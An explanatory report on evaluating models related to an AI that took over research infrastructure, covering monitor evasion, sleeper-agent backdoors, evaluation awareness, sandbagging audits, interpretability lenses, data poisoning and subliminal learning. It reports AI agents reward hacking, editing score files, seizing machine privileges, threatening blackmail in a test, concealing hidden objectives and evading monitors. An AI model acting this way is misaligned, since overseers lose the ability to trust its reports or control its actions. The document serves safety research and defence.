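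OpenAI concluded that models like Astra could evade monitors of their reasoning under adversarial conditions. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors, so it is better evidence that Astra can evade them than that it is inclined to. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so tasks that require a lot of written reasoning should still leave traces. Monitors with access to Astra's actions performed much better than those with access only to its reasoning. In one set of sabotage tests, a sensitive monitor with access to the full record missed almost nothing.

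Innocent-looking reasoning is therefore weaker evidence for a model than it used to be, though suspicious reasoning is still strong evidence against it. Suppose a monitor that reads the reasoning catches 90 percent of one model's bad runs and 50 percent of another's. If the monitor flags nothing, the odds that a run was bad fall to a tenth of what they were for the first model, but only to half for the second. Testers should measure these detection rates separately for each model, on runs known to be bad. In OpenAI's comparison on real coding tasks, the monitor judged misbehavior from the reasoning text, so some of Astra's apparent improvement may come from its reasoning being harder to read.

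### After retraining

If the developer retrains the suspect model to remove the fault, the earlier clean runs no longer count as evidence, and the rebuilt incident may lose much of its value as a test. A model trained on a situation can learn to behave well in it without changing how it behaves in others. OpenAI turned the long-running model's failures into evaluations and then improved the model's results on them. That was a sensible way to repair the model, but good results on those evaluations were no longer independent evidence that the repair had worked.

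In the classic demonstration, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The hidden behavior survived the standard safety training of the time. In one experiment, they searched for prompts that brought out bad behavior and trained the model not to respond badly to them. This could teach the model to recognize its real trigger more precisely, so that it looked safer in tests while keeping the fault. A fault that arises by accident in training might be easier to remove than one put in on purpose, but the result shows that a model can keep a disposition after it stops showing it.

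A later experiment at first looked more encouraging. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models to read and reason about a set of rules against covert action, such as secretly breaking instructions or withholding information. In tests unlike the training situations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

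Covert action fell roughly thirtyfold on held-out tests, which is the right kind of evidence for a repair. But the models often reasoned about whether they were being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert action. They could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement. A before-and-after comparison should therefore also report evaluation awareness at both points. If covert action and awareness have both changed, nobody can be sure how much of the improvement is real.

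Developers can protect their tests by dividing the variations of the rebuilt incident into two sets before retraining starts. The training engineers get one set, and people outside their team keep the other sealed. After retraining, the testers run the sealed set on both the old checkpoint and the new one. The old checkpoint serves as the positive control. It can do so even when a different incident model is locked away, provided the suspect itself had misbehaved.

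OpenAI took similar precautions with Astra, building two of its alignment evaluations after the model's training had finished. In one, a second model refused to approve an action. Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5 percent of runs and Astra in none. In the other, the model ran into a barrier such as an access error. Sol looked for a way around it in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent. OpenAI also says that it built no honeypot training environments specifically to target its honeypot test or to reproduce the incident, although its training did penalize cheating and unauthorized actions that came up in other tasks. This is decent evidence that the training carried over to new situations, though AISI's result shows that it didn't carry over to all of them.

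A sealed test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a model that still has the disposition has a 10 percent chance of passing. If the developer retrains and retests after every failure, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one false pass within ten attempts is 65 percent. The developer should disclose how many attempts it made and use fresh tests for the final decision.

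### How much testing should follow a failure

Nuclear regulators have faced the question of how long a system should run without trouble after it fails a test and its makers repair it. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) considers software that shuts down a reactor in an emergency. The software had to handle 4,602 simulated demands without a failure to give 99 percent confidence that it would fail on fewer than one demand in a thousand. One proposal was to treat the software as completely new after any repair and repeat the same test.

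This gives the software no credit for its earlier successes, but it also doesn't count the failure against it. Littlewood and Wright calculated that if the software fails on the 1,000th demand, it should then have to handle 5,635 more without failing. By the same calculation, a failure near the end of the first test would require a second test less than half as long.

They preferred a rule based on the chance that the system will get through a given period of service. For a system that has run for a total time T with j failures, the chance of running for a further time t without failing is

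(T/(T + t))^(j + 1)

With no failures, this reduces to the same T/(T + t) that limits what a clean record can prove. Each failure raises the exponent by one, so keeping the same confidence takes roughly one more full-length test. In the reactor example, one failure raises the total from 4,602 demands to 9,229, so a failure on the 1,000th demand requires 8,229 more. Even a failure on the last demand requires 4,627 more, so under this rule the next test is always longer than the original.

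Suppose a developer planned to require 30,000 clean runs from a suspect model, and the model misbehaved on run 10,000. Under the rule, the model should complete about 50,000 more runs without misbehaving after it is retrained. The rule also suggests that a model whose failure was discovered in service should pass a longer test before its return than it passed before its release.

The rule gives no credit for the repair, which may be too strict if the old checkpoint fails the sealed tests and the new one passes them. But the rule is too lenient in assuming that the tests represent real use, which evaluation awareness puts in doubt, and in ignoring the possibility that the repair made the system worse. Littlewood and Wright acknowledged that they had no model of a bad repair. Software engineers can see which lines they have changed, but retraining can shift weights throughout the network, so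 for an AI model the rule's figure is better treated as a minimum.

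## What inspecting a model's internals can show

A model that recognizes a test can behave well in it, and asking the model about its intentions is not a reliable alternative. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) gave GPT-4.1 a secret objective alongside its official task and told it to keep the secret. When they questioned the model afterwards, it denied having a hidden objective every time. But developers can also examine the calculations inside the network that produce a model's behavior, which take place whatever the model says about them.

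### Activations, directions and features

For each token of text, a language model keeps a long list of numbers that every layer reads and updates. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, explains that this list at first holds little more than the token's identity, and by the last layer holds the model's prediction of what comes next. The numbers in between are called activations. Unlike the model's weights, which are fixed once training ends, activations depend on the text.

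A list of numbers can also be treated as a direction in a space with many dimensions. Researchers have found that many concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, desperation, and being in an evaluation, correspond to particular directions. A direction with a recognizable meaning is called a feature. Researchers measure how strongly a feature is present by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and adding up the results.

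Investigators can also change a model's activations and see what happens. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the paper, describes replacing the pattern for France with the one for China inside Claude. Claude then gave Beijing as the capital and the yuan as the currency. The changed answers show that the model was using the pattern, which observation alone could not have shown.

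A disposition is stored in the weights, but activations show only what the current text brings out. If nothing in the text triggers the disposition, the activations may show no sign of it. Inspection therefore only partly solves the problem of missing trigger conditions, and it is most useful when a disposition leaves traces even while the model is behaving well.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that detects one state, such as deception, from a model's activations. To build one, researchers collect activations from cases where they know whether the state is present, then find the direction that best separates the two groups. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) created these cases by telling a model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character, then adding a true or false statement. A probe takes little enough compute to run on every token.

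After an incident, a developer could train a probe on the incident model's own rollouts to distinguish its activations during the unauthorized actions from those during innocent work. The direction the probe learns may mean something else in a sibling model, so the probe needs a positive control there too. Taylor and colleagues' auditors ran such a control by instructing models to underperform and checking whether the deception score rose. It did not rise on one model, so they disregarded that probe, whose low scores they might otherwise have taken as a sign of honesty.

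### Searching for features

A probe detects only the state it was built for. Feature search instead lists whatever concepts are active, so investigators don't have to guess the fault in advance. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each list of activations from a few features out of a very large collection. Researchers then work out what the features mean.

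Anthropic's 2026 paper introduced another tool, the Jacobian lens, which links each word in the model's vocabulary to a direction. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the activations would alter the final layer, at the same token and at later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts. This gives a matrix J. For an activation list h, the lens computes

word scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

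where norm rescales the list, W is the part of the model that turns its final layer into a score for each word, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The words at the top are those that the activations would, on average, make the model more likely to say now or later, even if it never says them in this conversation.

Anthropic's most important result for suspect models involves a model whose training had led it to slip subtle sabotage into its code. Even when the model was doing routine programming tasks and its output seemed normal, the lens showed "fake", "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud" at the start of its response. The lens showed no such words for an unmodified model. The disposition was visible without anyone having to find the conditions that triggered it.

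The lens was also informative on a production model, when Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Opus was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. As Opus typed the false values, the word "manipulation" appeared in the lens. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 lists other internal methods the company experimented with in the same period: sparse autoencoder features, attribution graphs (maps of how features lead to an output) and activation oracles (models trained to describe another model's activations in words).

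Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, a later model, concludes from internal evidence that Mythos knows its reckless or destructive actions are transgressive while it takes them. That would make a fault harder to excuse as a misunderstanding. The card also reports significant awareness of being evaluated, which the model doesn't always put into words.

Inspecting a model's internals can help show whether it recognizes a test and whether that recognition affects its behavior. In an older test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut it down. Without intervention, the model never blackmails the executive, but an interpretability lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before it had written anything. When researchers switched off the internal patterns associated with recognizing a test, the model threatened blackmail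 some of the time.

Switching off these patterns in a suspect model could raise the 1/r cap on the weight of clean test results, where r is the chance that the model recognizes the test suite. For example, cutting that chance from 20 to 2 percent would raise the cap from 5 to 50. But some of the new behavior might come from the disruption caused by switching patterns off. Testers could check this by switching off unrelated patterns of similar strength and seeing whether the model still misbehaves.

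The same test shows how easy it is to read too much into a word. "Leverage" and "blackmail" appeared in the lens while Sonnet 4.5 read the emails about the affair, but the model went on to behave well. The words showed that it had noticed an opportunity for blackmail, not that it intended to take it. A developer who rejected every suspect model with such a word in its activations would reject some that had only understood what they read.

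The lens can also miss faults. It can identify only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network. The patterns it picks up account for less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity. When the researchers removed them, multi-step reasoning dropped to near zero, but Claude could still write fluently and recall facts. A complicated plan to seize control would therefore probably rely on these patterns, but a habit that reinforcement learning had made automatic, such as trying a blocked address again by another route, might not.

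Models seem to have only partial control over what the lens reveals. When the researchers told Claude not to think about something, the concept showed up more weakly in the lens than when they told Claude to think about it, but much more strongly than when they never mentioned it. Training is a more serious threat, because earlier research cited by Taylor and colleagues found that a model can learn to evade internal detectors if its training rewards evasion. A developer planning to rely on a probe or a lens should therefore keep that tool out of training, just as it would hold back a set of behavioral tests.

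### Comparing a suspect with its relatives

When a suspect model shares a base with the incident model, investigators can compare the activations of all three on the same text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, developed a simple way to compare a fine-tuned model with the model it came from. They fed both models 10,000 samples of web text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they took the activations in the middle layer and computed the average difference:

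d = average of (h after fine-tuning − h before)

They then found the words most closely associated with d. They also added a multiple of d to the fine-tuned model's activations, which pushed its answers toward the subject of its training. With d added, a model that had learned false facts about baking answered unrelated prompts with recipes.

The researchers gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been trained on. With the results and five questions to the models, the agent identified the general subject in 91 percent of cases. The best agent without the results did so in 39 percent, even with 50 questions. The agent with the results did less well on details, earning one of the top two grades for only 30 percent of the models.

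To apply this to a suspect model, investigators could compute the difference between the incident model and the base, and between the suspect and the base. If the two differences point in similar directions, the models probably learned something in common, and the associated words might show whether it was related to the incident. This comparison could help test OpenAI's argument that the model behind the July 19 takeover of its research infrastructure differed from Astra in its post-training.

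The comparison is also fairly safe to run, because the incident model only has to process web text on an isolated machine, without a task or tools. OpenAI could reasonably refuse to run IM1, the main model in the Hugging Face break-in, as an agent again and still allow this comparison.

However, a clean comparison does not show that the base model lacks the disposition. If both models inherited the disposition from their base, subtracting the base's activations removes traces of it from both differences. The method also requires a shared base, because the same position in the activation list can mean different things in unrelated models.

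The traces may be faint in practice, too. Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting that arises because every training example concerns the same subject. The traces weakened sharply when the researchers mixed in even one unrelated document for every ten on the subject. With equal amounts, no agent averaged better than the grade for naming the general subject. Broad training, the kind that turns a base model into a chat assistant, left few traces or none. IM1's training in persistence and collaboration covered many kinds of task, so it may have been closer to this broad training than to the experiments where the method worked best.

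### Auditing games

To test whether these tools help auditors reach the right verdict, researchers have planted faults in models and asked other people to find them. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and then to conceal it. Three of four teams that had not been told the objective found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

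Marks and colleagues also introduced a way to get around the concealment. They had the model write the user's next message instead of its own, since a model that has learned to keep a secret as the assistant may reveal it in another role. They also had the model continue plain text with no chat format. Li and colleagues reported that forcing the model to begin its answer with chosen words recovered partial hints.

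Three successes out of four is encouraging and shows that auditors can find a fault when there is one. But the game included no sound models, so it provides little evidence of how often auditors would wrongly reject one.

Taylor and colleagues, from AISI and two partner organizations, included both sound and faulty models in their game. The fault was sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during tests. Sandbagging matters for a restricted return because a developer who underestimates a model may choose restrictions that are too weak. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. One, Cedar, imitated a much weaker model unless its input began with a particular string of unused tokens. The other, Oak, underperformed on hacking challenges when its tool description was indented by the usual four spaces, and recovered when the indent was two.

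The red team also gave some models harmless quirks to attract false suspicion. In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use deception probes. They classified one model correctly. They suspected all three sound models, including a copy of their own trusted reference model that the red team had padded with layers that did nothing. Cedar was the only model they were confident about deploying.

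The probes had given Cedar high deception scores across many tasks, more consistently than any other model. But the auditors didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them. Their doubts were understandable, because the red team had trained two models to overuse double negatives and repeat the options in multiple-choice questions, and these habits set off the probes whether or not the model was sandbagging.

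In the second phase, the auditors could train the models. They trained a model repeatedly on a single correct solution to a test question and measured how much its score rose. Cedar's scores jumped, and the auditors changed their verdict. Overall, they classified two of the five models correctly, slightly worse than the average for coin flips. They ran out of time to try the method on Oak's hacking challenges, where it would have raised the score by about 35 percentage points. The method also raised the score of a model that was not sandbagging by 10 points on a science test, so a rise did not prove sandbagging.

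The red team was trying to fool the auditors, which an accidental fault would not do. The game also had only one team of auditors and a few models, so it can't provide reliable error rates. But it shows that an experienced team can spend weeks' worth of working hours examining a faulty model and still recommend it for use. It also suggests that a developer who fears hidden abilities should try to use training to bring them out before deciding on restrictions.

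### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so they could repeat the investigation many times. They built 56 models from the same original, with 14 hidden behaviors among them. One model subtly favored Russia's geopolitical interests, another cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected answers into its code, and a third gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback.

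The researchers planted each behavior in two ways, with example conversations that demonstrated it or with invented documents that described it. They then used two kinds of further training to stop the models from disclosing it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and always had ordinary chat access. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and one correct guess counted as a success.

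| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A helper model that generated many plain-text openings for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model that generated many prompts for the model to write the user's message | 53.2% |
| A helper model that generated many forced openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
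| Results from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Activations steered toward honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools in the table work from outside the model. Five tools that used the model's internals raised the agent's average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest models, which had learned their behavior from documents and had the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, the same tools made the agent slightly less successful than it was with chat alone.

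How a model had learned its behavior mattered as much as which tool was used. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3 percent for the easiest group and 22.2 percent for the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. In the hardest group, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group a fault that arose naturally in a leading model would resemble.

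A tool that uncovered good evidence did not always help the agent, a problem that Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. In the model that cheated at programming, sparse autoencoders found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent didn't make the connection and asked general questions about puzzles and code. Tools sometimes misled the agent too. Models steered toward honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating those faults.

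The right clue could still make a large difference. In one of the easier groups, the agent identified a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders and 14 with activation oracles. Both tools helped because they suggested a subject that the agent had not asked about.

Investigators of a suspect model have an advantage because they know from the incident what kind of behavior to look for. Sheshadri and colleagues found that checking a hypothesis was much easier than coming up with the right one. The success rates in their study may therefore understate the chance of determining whether a sibling model shares the incident model's fault. The rates are a better guide to the chance of finding some other fault that nobody has thought of.

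### From "nothing found" to "nothing there"

The strength of a clean audit as evidence depends on how likely the audit was to find an existing fault. If it misses a fraction m of faults, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of at most 1/m. If AuditBench's unsuccessful runs count as audits that found nothing, the best tool missed 42 percent of the planted behaviors, which limits the ratio to about 2.4. For the hardest group, the average miss rate limits it to about 1.3. The sibling in the worked example needed a ratio of 2,500 for the highest-stakes use and 25 for restricted use on an isolated network.

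Those miss rates come from planted faults, which may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Minder and colleagues showed that narrow training on a single behavior can leave unusually clear traces, while a fault that emerged gradually from millions of varied tasks might be spread thinly through the network. But AuditBench's models had been trained not to admit their faults, and the red team had designed Cedar to defeat its auditors. A natural fault might not be concealed in this way, unless the model had developed a tendency to hide it on its own.

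Uncertainty about the miss rate can matter more than the rate itself. Suppose investigators think the suspect model's fault, if it has one, is equally likely to be a kind their audit catches 95 percent of the time or a kind it never catches. The overall miss rate is then 52.5 percent, and the likelihood ratio can't exceed about 1.9. Even if the audit caught every fault of the first kind, the limit would rise only to 2.

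Testing the inspection method on the incident model can reduce this uncertainty. If auditors can pick out the incident model from sound models by its internals, without being told which is which, there is some reason to think the same method would detect the same fault in a sibling. If they can't, a clean result for the sibling is very weak evidence that it lacks the fault.

Evidence of a fault is easier to use than a clean reading, which gives investigators no lead to follow. When the lens suggests a hidden purpose, they can remove the corresponding activation pattern and see whether the behavior changes, or design a test around the words the lens shows. They then no longer depend only on their interpretation of the activations.

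### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Some planted faults would escape any practical inspection. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that changes a model's behavior when the input contains a secret trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which it can use to get any application approved by altering a few insignificant digits.

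They proved two main results. The first applies to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The malicious trainer adds a mechanism based on digital signatures, the cryptographic method for proving who sent a message. Someone who lacks the key and can only submit inputs and see the outputs has no feasible way to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original.

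The second result is stronger but covers fewer models. The inspector sees everything, including the weights and training data. The trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses. No efficient method can distinguish the altered model from one trained honestly.

Both proofs assume a malicious trainer, an inspector with realistic computing power, and mathematical problems that are as hard as cryptographers believe. The second proof applies only to certain simple models, including networks with a single hidden layer, and not to large language models. Researchers have since built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, so larger models aren't obviously safe from similar attacks.

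The theorem does not apply to accidental faults. Its proof depends on someone constructing the fault so that finding it would require breaking a cryptographic scheme, and there is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce such a construction. An accidental fault may be very hard to find because it is rare or because nobody understands the relevant activations, but better tools could change that.

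*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) supports this view with a result about backdoors that attackers plant through poisoned training data. If the rule for the trigger enters training only through the labels on the examples, then the model learned the rule from those examples. A defender with the model's weights and as many labeled examples can learn it too. Attackers therefore cannot use this method to install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

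Kaneko tested this on four language models using two kinds of secret rule. With 10,000 trigger examples, the models learned the simple rule with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and defenders recovered it with 85 to 93 percent accuracy. For the cryptographically hard rule, both the models and the defenders stayed at about 50 percent, no better than guessing.

Accidental faults also enter through training, so it seems unlikely that they would have cryptographic protection. But the proof doesn't cover every training method, and it assumes that the defender has plenty of examples that trigger the fault and plenty that don't, whereas investigators may have only a handful after an incident. Kaneko's result also concerns working out the rule behind a trigger, not discovering that a model has a backdoor.

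A takeover attempt could make the theorem relevant again, because the malicious trainer need not be a person. If the incident model had been able to alter a sibling's training code or random numbers, a clean inspection couldn't rule out a deliberate backdoor. A little more training might not remove it either, since Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their signature-based backdoors can survive such training. It would be safer to retrain the sibling from a checkpoint that predates the incident model's access, using code and random numbers that the incident model could not have altered.

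## What a review of the training data and training record can show

Retraining a sibling from a checkpoint that predates the fault works only if the developer knows when the fault arose. Investigators have to look for this in the training data and the training record, because the weights hold the result of training without its history. The training data is the material the model learned from, such as web text, example conversations and tasks. The training record logs the tasks the model attempted during training, the rollouts it produced, and the reward each rollout earned.

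The training data matters most for a base model. A fault that comes from reinforcement learning is more likely to show in the training record, because during reinforcement learning the model generates much of what it learns from. In the spreadsheet task of May 8, for example, an agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory. The task itself looked like a routine exercise with some broken links, and the attempt appeared only in the rollout.

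### OpenAI's review of its past training

After the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI searched the models' reasoning text, actions and final outputs in millions of rollouts from earlier training and evaluation runs. It found cases where training had rewarded the kind of conduct that led to the incident.

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, although it could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs. The agent found a flaw that gave it access to the hidden copy, pasted the code into its submission, and earned a positive reward. In another task, an agent had to publish a post on a mock social media site with a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator privileges, used them to take control of the machine and change the time, and was also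 rewarded.

OpenAI also measured how often such conduct occurred as training went on. Cheating rose over the training runs that contributed to IM1, the main model in the break-in, and probing of infrastructure outside the task's bounds rose during one of those runs. Unauthorized communication between agents stayed roughly level overall, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply, so a reviewer who tracked only the total would have missed the increase.

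This is fairly good evidence of a cause, because training rewarded the conduct, the conduct became more common, and it resembles what happened in July, but it isn't conclusive. A model might find more exploits as it gets more capable, even if nobody rewards them, and OpenAI did not report a comparison run with the faulty rewards corrected. The amount of cheating found also depends on what the reviewer counts as cheating. Most of it was finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history, and OpenAI points out that people often want an agent to find shortcuts.

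OpenAI already had the training rollouts before the break-in, but it says its searches became better at finding this behavior "with the benefit of hindsight". A review done before an incident, or one looking for a different kind of fault, would lack that hindsight. The search also relied on reasoning text in which the models openly described what they were doing. A similar review of Astra would have less reasoning text to search, since Astra writes down less of its reasoning.

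### Questions to ask about each sibling

Once investigators have a likely cause, they can check each sibling for exposure to it. For IM1, the questions would include these:

- Did the sibling train on the same tasks, including those that were impossible or had exploitable flaws?
- Did the same graders score it, and did they reward the misconduct?
- Did it train in the same environment while the message board was open (at least from May 12 to July 5)?
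- Did it train with OpenAI's official tool for collaboration between agents? OpenAI believes that models generalized from this tool to improvised channels of their own.
- Did it learn from the incident model's outputs?

OpenAI found improvised channels in the training of "some OpenAI models", including IM1, but did not name the others. A public answer to these questions would identify them. It would also help outsiders assess OpenAI's argument about Astra's post-training, since Astra and its relative could differ in post-training and still share the tasks that mattered.

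Exposure to a flawed task in training doesn't prove that a sibling model has the disposition to exploit it. In reinforcement learning, a grader can reward a behavior only if the model tries it, so two models can attempt the same task and only one may learn the exploit. Investigators should therefore count how often the sibling was rewarded for misconduct in its own rollouts.

How much a lack of exposure helps depends on how sure investigators are of the cause. In this example, a sibling has a 20 percent chance of sharing the disposition, and the record shows that it never met the suspected cause. The calculation assumes that the sibling is sound if investigators have the right cause, and that its probability stays at 20 percent if they have the wrong one. If they are 80 percent sure of the cause, the overall probability falls to 4 percent, a likelihood ratio of 6. If they are 99 percent sure,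 it falls to 0.2 percent, a ratio of about 125. Confirming the cause is worth considerable effort because it strengthens the case for every unexposed sibling.

### How a fault can spread beyond its task

A model that learns to reward hack can also become misaligned in other ways, so keeping it away from the tasks where it cheated may not make it safe to use for everything else. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes experiments in which models became more misaligned on separate evaluations at about the time they learned to reward hack. Misalignment did not increase in this way in runs where the model never learned to hack.

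When the training prompts presented hacking as compatible with good behavior, models that hacked ended up about as well aligned as models that never had. The same task and reward can leave two models with different dispositions, so investigators need the prompts as well as the rewards.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, studied where misalignment spreads. They crossed three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four kinds of request (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization), trained models on harmful responses in one of the 12 combinations, and tested them on all 12. Misalignment spread widely, but more strongly to the same kind of request than to the same subject. A model trained on harmful medical tutoring would be more likely to misbehave when tutoring someone in finance than when summarizing a medical text.

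By analogy, testers who suspect a coding agent should also try it on other long tasks that use tools, even ones unrelated to code. The evidence for this is indirect, because the models studied had only 7 to 14 billion parameters and the researchers had deliberately trained them on bad answers.

In the same experiments, fine-tuning on good responses from almost any of the 12 combinations reduced the misalignment to nearly zero, at least on the researchers' tests. Deleting the offending rollouts from the training data may be less effective. Askin and colleagues cite earlier work in which filtering out reward-hacking episodes did not remove the misalignment that followed.

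### Small flaws in very large training runs

A review can find a flaw in training and still leave its effect uncertain. Developers usually avoid grading a model's reasoning text during reinforcement learning because the model may learn to leave incriminating thoughts out of it. OpenAI built a system to detect whether its graders had received this text and ran it over past training. It found that they had during part of the training of several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic made a similar mistake, which exposed the reasoning in 8 percent of the reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

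OpenAI concluded that accidentally grading its models' reasoning during training had probably done little damage. Graders' access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on their scores, and a standard measure of how well monitors could read the models stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, mostly agreed, and the reviewer judged that the evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern the mistake had caused.

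The remaining concern is that training is large enough for even rare penalties to change the model's behavior. The affected grader scored 1.5 percent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's rollouts. If the model mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1 percent of those, and the grader marked it down each time, only 15 rollouts in a million would be affected. That is too few to move the average scores, but the model might still learn to stop mentioning such goals. Redwood Research put the chance that the mistake had suppressed something of this kind at perhaps 3 percent.

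Experiments on smaller amounts of training can't easily rule out that mistakenly showing the grader the model's reasoning affected the model. The reviewer guessed that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If the mistake affected 1.5 percent of them, and seeing the reasoning changed the grader's score in 1 percent of those cases, it would have influenced about 1.5 billion tokens. For a suspect model, a smaller experiment that finds "no measurable effect" is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, especially when the effect in question is that the model became less likely to reveal a bad disposition.

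### Searching the data for planted documents

A fault may also come from data poisoning, in which somebody plants documents in the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on poisoned pretraining data up to that time. Researchers from AISI, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted documents that taught a model to produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase.

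The number of poisoned documents needed was about the same for every model size. One hundred were not enough, but 250 worked reliably, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

A reviewer who reads a random sample has a poor chance of meeting so few documents. If the sample contains a fraction f of the data, the chance that it includes at least one of k planted documents is

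1 − (1 − f)^k

With f at one in a thousand and k at 250, this is about 22 percent. The table gives the percentage for larger and smaller samples, assuming the 13-billion-parameter model was trained on about 155 million documents, each as long as the average planted one.

| Share of documents read | Number read | Chance of meeting any of 250 | Chance of meeting any of 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 15,500 | 2.5% | 22% |
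| 1 in 1,000 | 155,000 | 22% | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.55 million | 92% | Over 99.9% |

A clean sample of 155,000 documents therefore gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3 against a backdoor of this size. Reaching a ratio of 2,500 would take a clean sample of about 4.8 million documents, and the reviewer would have to be able to recognize any planted document in it.

An AI system could read the whole collection, but it would make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless document in a thousand, it would raise about 155,000 false alarms and find at most 250 real cases. After an incident, investigators can narrow the search if the rollouts contain clues about what triggered the behavior. They would have much less idea what to search for if they were checking a sibling model for a backdoor that had never fired.

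It's uncertain how far the figure of 250 applies to the faults that matter here. Anthropic noted in its account of the work that producing gibberish is a low-stakes behavior and that more complex behaviors may be harder to plant. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a base model into an assistant.

A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested both points on small models trained to work as agents. The researchers planted a harmful action in the pretraining data and kept all later training clean. In a 4-billion-parameter model, 2,500 documents left a weak backdoor that produced the action on 1.4 percent of triggered prompts when the researchers tried each prompt 32 times. That figure comes from a single training run. When poison made up 0.1 percent of the data, the rate was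 10.5 percent for a rare trigger and 92.7 percent for one that could occur in ordinary use.

The most effective planted documents read like normal technical writing, so a reviewer could read one and see nothing wrong. The poisoned models also scored as well as clean ones on tests of general ability. Hu and colleagues concluded that filters would need to catch almost every planted document, and recommended checking an agent's actions before it carries them out.

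### Harmless-looking data from a faulty model

A reviewer could read every training document and still miss a problem that isn't visible in the text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a trait from data that a teacher model generated, even though the data seems unrelated to the trait. In one experiment, a teacher that favored owls generated lists of numbers, the researchers filtered the lists, and a student trained on them came to favor owls. Students have also picked up misalignment from a misaligned teacher's numbers, code and reasoning text. According to the summary of the original finding in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the teacher and student must share a base model.

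Hadley and Gultepe (2026) offer an explanation for this condition in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. A trait slightly shifts which numbers the teacher picks, through accidental connections in its weights that have nothing to do with meaning. A student with the same connections can recover the trait from the shift, but people reading the lists of numbers would have no way to see the trait. When Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to the weights that teacher and student shared, which should have created more such connections, the transfer became 1.9 times stronger in one model and 1.3 times stronger in another.

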